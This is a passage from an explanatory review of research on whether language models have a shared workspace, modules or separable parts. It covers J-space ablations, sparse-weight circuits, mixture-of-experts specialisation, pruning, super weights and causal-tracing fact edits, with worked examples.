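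If the directions work as a broadcast, swapping one for another should affect many different computations. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" direction changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer was the model's top answer in 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly active.

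Other tasks were unaffected. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked about a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model must also represent the language outside the J-space, in a form it can use to write but apparently not to answer questions.

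### What bypasses the workspace

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream at any layer. A small part of a vector can have a large effect, though, so this share does not measure how much of the processing uses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of hidden steps into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Changing the inside part produced the intended answer 61% of the time, and changing the outside part did so 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when they prevented the change from spreading into the J-space in later layers.

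Testing what the model can do without the workspace gives a better indication of what bypasses it. The researchers removed the ten most active directions at every position, across a band of layers, but spared those for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge the tone of a text and copy answers out of a passage almost as well as before. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became much worse. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

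Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive the ablation as automatic and the others as flexible. They say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing it. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition. Even so, the ablation results count against the idea that every computation runs through one common store.

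There is also some evidence that parts of the model serve the J-space. Feed-forward layers amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random directions. The researchers also switched off the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that copy J-space directions most strongly and accurately. In a test where they inserted a concept into the residual stream and asked the model what it noticed, this cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

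### A workspace without modules?

In the original theory, the workspace exists because the brain has modules. Processors that work in isolation need some way to exchange results, and according to Dehaene and Naccache, conscious access evolved to connect them. Evidence of a true global workspace would therefore also be evidence of specialised parts.

Gurnee and colleagues report no evidence that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules with specific functions. The groups of neurons that Han and colleagues found for language and for three kinds of reasoning could be such modules, but neither study tests whether those groups exchange information through the J-space.

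*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, writing for the research organisation Eleos AI, accept that some representations are unusually available for reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these form a single system. A model might instead have many circuits, more or less connected to one another, and it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would then mean. They also point out a possible selection effect: the Jacobian lens selects directions with a large influence on later output, so it is not very surprising that those directions influence many parts of the network.

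Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, found the case for a shared working memory convincing. He argues that many circuits use a concept like "basketball", so it is efficient for them all to use the same direction for it. A concept that only one circuit produces and only one other reads doesn't need a standard direction. On this view, the shared space is a common format between circuits, like an interface between parts of a computer program.

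Nanda and two colleagues also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights. They reproduced several of the findings, some only weakly. Swapping hidden steps worked, but swapping the answers at the same layers worked better, so the test did not show that the model had used the steps. The experiments on poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or the weaker model could explain this. So the general idea of a shared space has more support than many of its details, most of which come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

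### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The same methods give better evidence about planning than ChatGPT's five-stage stories did. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and when they inserted "green", the model wrote a line that led up to that word.

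Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Sonnet 4.5. After "The soldier marched into the night," the direction for "fight" was active at the start of the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". Replacing it with the direction for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. This is one of the effects that Nanda's team could not reproduce in Qwen.

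The chain-rule objection to Benzon's stories would apply to the finished couplets alone, since accurate next-token probabilities are enough to produce rhymes. But the researchers also changed something inside the network and saw the effect several words later. This is evidence about how the network arrives at its probabilities, which the chain rule leaves open.

The network also doesn't have to work out the rhyme from scratch for every word, because later positions can read the keys and values from the line break. As *information flow in transformers* explains, each layer reads only its own stored results. If a rhyme takes shape halfway through the network, the first layers can't read it at the next word, but the later layers can. A plan can therefore persist in the stored values, although Benzon's critics said that a model carries nothing forward except the text.

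Choosing a rhyme word a few tokens ahead falls far short of the whole-story plan Benzon had in mind. Longer texts also require other abilities, such as keeping track of who the princess is. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) argue in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* that transformers fail to form globally consistent representations of entities because they rely mainly on which words tend to occur together. If this is right, a model could choose its rhymes in advance and still have no stable representation of its characters.

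The plans researchers have found are more localized than "smeared" suggests. Exchanging two directions in the residual stream was enough to replace "fight" with "light", even though many weights may contribute to those directions. To test Benzon's idea in a similar way, researchers could look for a representation of the ending while the model writes "Once upon a time", replace it with one of a different ending, and check whether the dragon, the rescue and the celebration change to fit.

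## What happens when sparsity or modules are built in?

Training can give a transformer much smaller circuits than it would otherwise have, or groups of parts that still work when most of the others are missing. So far, getting small circuits has taken a lot of computing, with the sparse models in the main study needing 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. Separable parts have smaller drawbacks, and in some experiments they lowered accuracy by only a point or two. These experiments show what a network can do under a constraint, but whether an ordinary dense network does the same has to be tested on the dense network itself.

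### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers whose weights are nearly all zero. The models were similar in design to GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until the sparsest models had only about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. They also limited activations so that about 1 in 4 was nonzero. Giving each neuron only a few connections makes it hard to spread a concept over many places.

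The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because different code follows in each case.

For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model held at its average activations. The nodes are small parts of the model, such as single neurons, single attention channels, or the places where a component reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A circuit had to reach an error of 0.15, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 86%.

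The circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted Python code equally well. Some of this difference arises because the researchers measured size by counting edges. If ten neurons in a dense model each take the same ten inputs, they have 100 edges, even if most of the weights matter little. A sparse circuit with the same nodes might have 15. The sixteenfold difference therefore doesn't mean that a dense model needs 16 times as many neurons.

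Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits and left the rest of each network intact. Task performance fell sharply, so the models did rely on the circuits. The researchers acknowledge that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

### A circuit that closes a quotation

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to describe completely. Suppose the model has read the start of a Python string and has to end it:

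1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive at the token with the opening quotation mark, whichever kind it is. A second neuron is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key and the second neuron's signal as a value.
3. At the last token, the head's query is always positive, so the head attends to the position with a large key, which is the opening mark.
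4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value raises the score of the double mark, and a negative one raises the score of the single mark.

For example, suppose the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens, and the query is 1. The softmax formula then gives the opening mark about 97% of the head's attention. If the value at the opening mark is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, and the other tokens have value 0, the head outputs about 1.95 for a double mark and −1.95 for a single one.

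The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Even in this very sparse model, most of their connections lead outside the circuit. Some of its nodes also respond to other things in ordinary Python code. The circuit is small and necessary to the model, but the connection count gives no reason to call it a module.

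Another circuit counts opening brackets to determine whether to close one list or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. This circuit is less isolated, with 283 connections between its six channels and the rest of the network. The researchers also left several dozen other components out of their description of it.

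Knowing the method lets researchers predict the model's mistakes. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a flat list of the same length. If the nested list has 40 tokens, its average is only 0.05, and the model should mistake it for a flat one. The unablated model does make this mistake on long lists. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list can also make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one.

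### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues found that removing more weights from a model of fixed total size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. A wider model has more possible positions for those connections, and each neuron has fewer connections.

However, the researchers struggled to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their training method also leaves many neurons dead. They expect to improve on this, but they doubt that networks with zeros scattered among their weights will ever be as efficient as dense ones, so they don't propose to build the most capable models this way. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

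These costs may help explain why ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. A dense model predicts text better for the same money, so a developer who cares only about prediction has no reason to train for small circuits.

### Can a single weight have a meaning?

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether a single nonzero weight has one describable function across all the text a model handles. It tests weights in the feed-forward layers of two sparse and two dense models.

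Researchers set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then used these places to write up to 100 short computer programs, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight in a model that writes stories, the predictions that changed most were near words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

To test a guess, the researchers restored the weight only where the program predicted it would matter, and then only where it predicted it wouldn't. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the prediction error by 0.010. If restoring it at the predicted positions reduces that increase to 0.002, the guess has recovered 80% of the effect. If restoring it at all the other positions instead reduces the increase only to 0.009, those positions account for 10%. A guess passed if the predicted positions recovered at least 75%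 of the effect, the other positions recovered at most 25%, and the predicted positions made up no more than half of the total.

Finally, the guess had to hold up on new text. The table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed once on new text and the share that passed reliably over ten further samples.

| Model | Passed once | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
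| Sparse, stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column.) The two story models make the best comparison because they have the same design and training text. By the stricter measure, a nonzero weight in the sparse story model was about six times as likely to have a reliable description as one in the other. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model lacked a reliable description by that measure.

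The low rates in dense models are weak evidence that their computation has no separate parts. Few individual weights in those models had a large effect on the predictions, so there was little for a program to describe. Separate channels can also share all their weights, like the sum and difference channels of the two-by-two matrix, and then no individual weight would have a simple description.

### Do experts divide by subject?

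A mixture of experts is also sparse, because its router leaves most of the weights unused for any one token, even though nearly all of them are nonzero. The usual training objective rewards accurate predictions and adds a penalty if the router uses some experts much more than others. It doesn't require the experts, despite their name, to specialize in subjects such as law or biology.

Two models described in 2024 papers, Mixtral and OLMoE, became the standard examples. Mixtral, from Mistral AI, has 8 experts per layer and uses 2 for each token, while OLMoE has 64 and uses 8. Researchers disagree about what the OLMoE results were. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, cite the Mixtral paper as evidence that experts respond to syntax or particular tokens, and the OLMoE paper as evidence that they specialise in subjects. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, cite the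 same OLMoE paper as evidence that experts specialise by surface features, such as which token they receive. The two readings can overlap, since an expert that handles the word "patent" will mostly run on legal texts.

Herbst and colleagues propose that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in narrow tasks. They tested how well the activity of single neurons in 12 models predicts 58 properties of the text, such as whether a word is a verb. The best single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model usually predicted a property better than the best one in a dense model, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token.

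There are two reasons for caution. First, a mixture of experts has far more neurons to choose from than a dense model that does the same amount of arithmetic. To address this, the researchers compared OLMoE with a dense model of about the same total size, and OLMoE still did better. Second, they tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

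Next, they had a language model describe several hundred experts, based on the texts in which each one added the largest vector to the residual stream. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics, and another completes chemical names. An expert in a Qwen model deals with the provinces and counties of Iran. For most experts, a second language model could use the description to tell texts that activated the expert from texts that activated other experts.

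The evidence that these experts cause the predicted words is weaker. In sentences written to suit a particular OLMoE expert, that expert was usually among the layer's eight largest contributors to the target word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so this shows little more than that the router selected it. The router also left the same experts out in 80% of the sentences written for other experts, which is better evidence.

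To decide whether experts specialize in broad subjects or narrow tasks, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into 10 broad groups and into as many as 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far the words an expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In the last layers, the difference was much greater with narrow groups, which they take as support for narrow tasks. However, splitting a group into smaller ones can only increase such a measure or leave it unchanged. They sorted the words with k-means, which doesn't produce neatly nested groups, but the same tendency should apply. A fairer comparison would include an artificial expert specializing in a broad subject.

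### Experts used for nearly everything

A few experts seem to run regardless of subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They grouped the subjects into nine fields, averaged the router's weight for each expert in each field, and compared each field's highest-weighted experts.

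The overlap between the sets of experts used for two fields averaged about 0.87, where overlap is the number of shared experts divided by the number that appear in either set. For example, two sets of eight that share seven experts have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78. In the layers the researchers describe in detail, between two and five experts received 30% to 70% of the routing weight. They call such a group a "standing committee". Its members often handled question words and common words such as "the", while technical terms went to many different experts.

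These figures probably understate how much experts specialise. By default, the study recorded the router's choice only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions tend to end the same way in every subject, so the router may have been responding to the format. The researchers also examined ordinary web text, but most of their evidence comes from MMLU.

Wang, Xu and colleagues switched off the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the model may have lost the ability to answer in the required form as well as some of its knowledge. They did not compare this with switching off other experts, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specific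 to the committee.

Their results are compatible with some experts being narrow specialists. If a model uses eight experts per token, three of them could do general work while the other five depend on the word and its context. Averaging over a whole field would make the three general experts stand out and hide most of the variation in the other five.

### Training experts to work in groups

Since most ordinary experts are not specialists in a subject, removing the apparently irrelevant ones does a lot of damage. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a model called EMO to avoid this. It has 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion per token, and 128 experts per layer. The researchers did not label any text by subject. They relied on the fact that the words in one document usually concern the same thing:

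1. The router calculates a probability for every expert at every token, as usual.
2. The program averages these probabilities over the whole document.
3. The experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
4. Every token in the document has to choose its experts from this pool.

For example, a document might have two tokens and a layer four experts. The router gives the experts 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the first token, and 10%, 35%, 10% and 45% for the second. The averages are 30%, 32.5%, 12.5% and 25%, so a pool of two contains the first two experts. The second token then goes to the second expert instead of the fourth. Over many documents, experts that serve the same kind of text end up in the same pools.

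Calculating the usual penalty for uneven use from only a few documents at a time pushes the tokens of one document towards different experts, which works against having them share a pool. The researchers calculated it over many documents at once, so that different documents would use different experts. They also varied the size of the pool at random, because a model trained with a single size did badly with any other.

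They then chose the most relevant experts for each field in MMLU and a harder version of it, and deleted the rest. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point, while a standard model with the same design and training text lost about 10. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. With all its experts, the standard model scored only 42.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so losing 15 points on that test would leave it barely better than guessing.

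The full EMO model roughly matched the standard one, although it scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, it got 12.0% right, compared with 13.9% for the standard model. In this experiment, EMO training produced separable experts, which ordinary training did not, with little loss in performance.

The groups in EMO all use the same attention layers and one shared expert per layer, so they are not complete models. Also, even if a model keeps an ability when other experts are removed, removing that ability's own experts may not remove only that ability. Other training methods try to make this selective removal possible by confining chosen knowledge to particular weights.

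### Modules that work alone

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, found that a part of a network can specialise without being able to work by itself. They divided a layer of 512 neurons in small image classifiers into four modules, and only the most active module stayed on for each image. The training objective rewarded a clear winner for every image and equal use of the modules over many images, but gave no information about which images belong together.

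The modules still came to divide the images by content. The researchers measured this with mutual information, which is zero if the winning module is unrelated to the image's class, and about 1.39 if the class always determines which of four equally used modules wins. Mutual information was 0.65 in the modular networks and 0.04 in ordinary ones. Related classes, such as breeds of dog, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. The modular networks classified photographs from 100 classes with 57.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for ordinary networks.

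In a second version, the objective was the same but all four modules stayed on during training. Each kind of image again had its own most active module, but accuracy fell when the researchers switched off the other three, because the modules had learned to rely on one another. When the researchers instead switched on all four modules in networks whose modules had learned to work alone, accuracy fell from 58.1% to 53.5% in one network and from 59.4% to 36.2% in a network with two divided layers.

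The study also includes an ablation test with an ordinary network as a control. For every class, the researchers removed the most active module. The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on that module's own classes and on the others.

| Network | Layer | Own classes | Other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing modules | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
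| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, the difference is nearly the same in both networks, although the "modules" of the ordinary network are just blocks of neighbouring neurons. Removing the block most active for a class will usually hurt that class more than others. This selective effect is therefore poor evidence of modules unless it is larger than in a control, as it is in the third layer.

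### Modules from a penalty on weights

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a small feed-forward network to compute five results from two numbers a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They did not divide the network into modules in advance. A penalty on the absolute value of every weight pushed weights towards zero unless they were useful.

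They then removed each weight separately and measured how much each of the five results changed. For each rule, they kept only the most influential weights, at most a quarter of each matrix, and switched off the rest. Each remaining subnetwork did well on its own rule and worse on the others. With a strong penalty, the subnetworks were much smaller and kept nearly all of the full network's accuracy. Penalising the square of each weight did not have this effect, because it shrinks weights without removing them.

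Weights specialised mainly in the later layers. On a score that rises as a weight's influence concentrates on one rule, the median in the last hidden layer was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, while the first layer still served several rules. The task probably encourages this pattern, since each rule has its own output neurons, so each of the last weights can serve only one rule. A language model produces all its answers through the same vocabulary scores, so its outputs don't impose this division on its last layers.

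The researchers also connected the subnetworks in new ways to compute a(a + b). In one, they passed a and b through the addition subnetwork, rounded the output to zeros and ones, and passed it to the multiplication subnetwork together with a. In the other, they computed a² and ab separately and added them. Both methods came close to or exceeded the full network's accuracy on this rule without any retraining. They also worked in networks trained without the sparsity penalty, but the subnetworks there were larger.

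This differs from Zhang's result for a vision transformer, where removing up to 90% of the weights did not make the circuits smaller or more separate. Zhang pruned a finished model, while the penalty here acted from the start of training. The five rules may also be easier to separate than a thousand classes of photos. Shi, Ouyang and Qian got similar results from a very small transformer, but they defined the rules and outputs themselves. They leave open whether the method would work where nobody knows the tasks in advance.

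### Letting tokens choose their path

Engineers can also let training decide the order of the parts. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025) built models from transformer blocks that have no fixed order. At each step, a router sends every token to one or two of these modules. A token can visit the same module several times, and in some versions it can skip a step. A token can attend only to tokens in the same module at that step, so it has much more restricted access to information than in a standard transformer.

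One of their language models has 36 modules and 22 routing steps, which allows about 10³⁴ paths. With one module per step, its prediction error was 2.754, compared with 2.720 for a standard model that does a similar amount of arithmetic. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of 6.4% and 6.6% for the right token. A version with two modules per step did better than the standard model, at 2.674, but had about 600 million parameters in total instead of 406 million.

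Many of the paths are easy to interpret. One of the most common paths carries forms of "to be", such as "is" and "were", and another carries full stops. An early router sent "breakfast", "lunch" and "dinner" to the same module, and word fragments to another.

Path frequencies also follow a power law. In the trained language model, the tenth most common path is about one sixteenth as common as the first. In an untrained model with random weights, it is about one tenth as common, so most of the unevenness does not come from learning. In a similar model for images, the untrained routers also grouped patches that looked alike, though only by superficial features. Trained image models grouped patches by content, such as brass instruments, which is stronger evidence of learning.

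Cowsik and colleagues claim only "some indications" of modularity. They describe which tokens go to which modules, but their main evidence doesn't include removing a module and testing which abilities survive. A module that receives all the full stops might process them the same way another module would.

### Looking for the same structure in dense models

Constraining a network can change the solution it learns, as well as make that solution easier to see. For example, softplus and tanh networks learned the same tasks with different degrees of modularity. A circuit found in a sparse model therefore suggests but doesn't show how a dense model works.

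Gao and colleagues tested two such hypotheses by training sparse models together with a dense one. At every layer, a pair of maps called a bridge translated the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

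The dense model must therefore have a direction that affects its choice of quotation mark, but it might compute that direction differently from the sparse circuit, which uses two neurons and one attention head. Training also rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one, so their agreement doesn't show that the two would have learned the same method independently.

The bracket circuit allows a comparison of sparse and dense models that doesn't need a bridge. The researchers found the error on long nested lists by studying a sparse model, and dense models of similar ability made the same error. Those dense models may also count brackets by averaging over the text, although other counting methods could fail on long lists too.

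## Can parts be removed or edited without disturbing the rest?

Engineers can delete a large share of an ordinary model's weights, sometimes as much as half, with little effect on its standard test scores. It is much harder to delete one chosen piece of knowledge and leave everything else intact, unless the model was trained from the start to keep that knowledge in particular weights. Lasting changes like these are a practical test of modularity, because if a network had a separate part for biology, deleting that part should remove the model's knowledge of biology and little else.

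### Pruning single weights

Pruning means permanently setting weights to zero, usually to make a model smaller or faster. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the inputs, so it may delete a small weight that regularly multiplies large inputs. Wanda, the method introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products.

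Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5 and 0.2, with typical inputs of 0.1 and 2. Its total is then 0.05 + 0.4, or 0.45. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, 0.2, which leaves a total of 0.05. Wanda deletes the 0.5 because 0.05 is the smaller product, which leaves a total of 0.4.

*SparseGPT* (2023) describes a method that also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones. In the example, it could raise the 0.2 to 0.225, which restores the total to 0.45 for this input. The method removed at least half of the weights from large GPT-style models without retraining and with little loss of accuracy. It took a few hours on a single graphics processor, even for a model with 175 billion parameters.

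Not every model tolerates pruning. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compared pruning methods by perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to the right token. Magnitude pruning gave the worst perplexity, while Wanda and SparseGPT kept most models close to their original perplexity. But Wanda raised the perplexity of Falcon 7B from 19.9 to 85.7, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 5% to 1.2%.

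*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Ajay Jaiswal and colleagues that simple magnitude pruning can remove 30% to 50% of a model's weights without retraining. Performance collapses when pruning goes beyond a sharp threshold.

More recent work has found damage that short tests can miss. According to *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), pruned models often get stuck repeating the same words or phrases. Further training restores some of their knowledge but does not fully stop the repetition. Replacing a few high-probability tokens just as a loop begins is often enough to avoid it. A pruned model could therefore still answer multiple-choice questions correctly but be unable to write a page of text. Similarly, a reduced network can keep the same preferred token while its other probabilities change.

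### Removing whole layers

Engineers can also remove entire layers. *PIP* (2025) presents a method for finding the layers a model can best do without, and tests it on OPT, a family of dense models Meta released in 2022. The table gives the perplexity after removing different shares of the layers.

| Model | Intact | About 1 in 8 removed | About 1 in 5 removed | About 3 in 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
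| OPT, 1.3B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 38.7 | 98.9 |
| OPT, 2.7B | 15.2 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| OPT, 6.7B | 13.2 | 15.6 | 19.8 | 35.3 |

Removing layers harmed larger models less. But after losing 10 of its 32 layers, the largest model in the table predicts text worse than the intact model with 1.3 billion parameters, even though it still has about 4.6 billion. The remaining layers evidently don't make a good smaller model by themselves.

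Whether a layer can be removed also depends on its position. Kervadec and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models still performed well without some of their middle layers, while the early and late layers were critical. This is plausibly because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so if one middle layer is missing, the next still receives a vector similar to its usual input.

How many layers a model needs also depends on the task. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) examines models that turn a text into a single vector for search and similar tasks. The researchers removed the last layers and trained the remaining ones to produce these vectors. Most models performed only slightly worse after losing 10% to 30% of their layers. One Qwen model improved slightly at 10% but got distinctly worse at 30%. This fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that later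 layers mostly refine the probabilities for the next token, which isn't necessary for producing a search vector.

### Unused, redundant or rarely needed

If a model does as well as before without some of its parameters, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The parameters were unused. The output weights of a dead neuron, for example, never affect any text.
- They were redundant, so other parameters could take over their work, as GPT-2's backup heads did for the name movers.
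- They were rarely needed. Weights that matter only for Finnish will seem useless in a test that contains no Finnish.

Average scores can hide the damage from deleting rarely needed weights, even when the test includes texts that need them. Suppose some weights matter for only one token in 10,000, and deleting them raises the prediction error on that token by 5 nats. The probability of the right token falls to less than 1% of what it was, but the average error over all tokens rises by only 0.0005 nats.

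To tell the three cases apart, researchers have to delete parts together as well as separately, and test the model on a wide range of texts. Oskin's predictions together drew on most of the network, so many components that one prediction doesn't need probably contribute to others.

Deleting a part can improve one ability while harming another. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves this for a toy network in which training assigns each of three features to one attention head. One feature interferes with task A but helps with task B. If its head carries neither of the other two features, deleting that head reduces the error on task A from about t² to nearly zero and raises the error on task B from about t² to 4t², where t depends on the strength of the features. The probability that this feature has a head to itself is 4/9, as one would expect if each feature went to one of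 three heads at random, since each of the other two would then have a two-in-three chance of going to a different head.

We learn little about modules from general pruning, because the weights it deletes are scattered through the network and may have nothing in common except a small effect on average. In Zhang's study of a vision transformer, pruning made the connections more clustered but did not make the circuits more separate.

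### One weight that ruins the text

A few weights can't be removed without disrupting the whole model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero makes the model produce gibberish. They call it a super weight. The table compares removing it with removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight. Accuracy is averaged over a set of standard tests.

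| Version of Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without the super weight, but with its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is an output weight of one neuron in an early layer. It multiplies that neuron's large activation and adds the product to one dimension of the residual stream, where it stays until the end because later layers only add to the stream. This value is one of the massive activations that Mingjie Sun and colleagues had described, and deleting the super weight shrinks it by 75%. When Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the massive activation, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

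Removing the super weight shifts probability to very common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the model without the super weight ranks "the" first, at 9.0%.

Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had at most three super weights, and the most in any model was six. The same positions seem to matter for every text. Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions in OLMo-1B that produced the largest activations in all 1,000 passages they tried.

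They also repeated the deletion in five of the models for which Yu and colleagues had listed super weights, and perplexity rose enormously in each. In OLMo-7B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to over 42,000, but the model still answered 60.5% of a set of multiple-choice school science questions correctly, down from 73.3%.

Subramanian and colleagues deleted large weights in five other models, found no measurable effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. But they chose those weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues look for weights that produce a sudden jump in activation. Yu and colleagues had already shown that most large weights hardly matter, so the five negative results don't establish that these models have no super weights.

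In mixture-of-experts models, the critical part may be a whole expert. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial in many such models. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) describes searching four mixture-of-experts models for single critical weights. Only a Qwen3 model stopped writing coherently when he zeroed the candidates. He suggests that the usual methods of spreading tokens over the experts prevent any one weight from becoming indispensable, but he did not test this.

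A super weight is not a module, because it affects all of the model's abilities at once and has no ability of its own. It shows that importance can be extremely concentrated, which is hard to reconcile with Benzon's picture of everything smeared over billions of weights. But it doesn't show whether the rest of the network divides into parts.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried a more selective kind of change in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact, using a form of patching called causal tracing:

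1. Run the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record the residual vectors. The model continues with "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model no longer knows the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the recorded vectors. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored vector carries information about the answer.

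In GPT-2 XL, restoring vectors at the last token of the subject had a strong effect in the middle layers, and the feed-forward layers there seemed to contribute most of it. Meng and colleagues therefore treated such a layer as a lookup table. Let k be the list of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and let W be the matrix of output weights. The layer adds Wk to the residual stream. To change the fact, they look for a vector v that would make the model give the new answer, and then alter W so that it turns k into v. In a simplified form, the new matrix is

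W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

The edit can change nearly every weight in the matrix and still be selective. For a different subject with activations q, the layer's output changes by

(v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k)

If k is (1, 0) and q is (0, 1), their dot product is zero and the edit doesn't affect the second subject. If q is (0.6, 0.8), the second subject receives 60% of the change meant for the first. Meng and colleagues used a version of the formula adjusted to disturb common activation patterns as little as possible, but it can't avoid all overlap.

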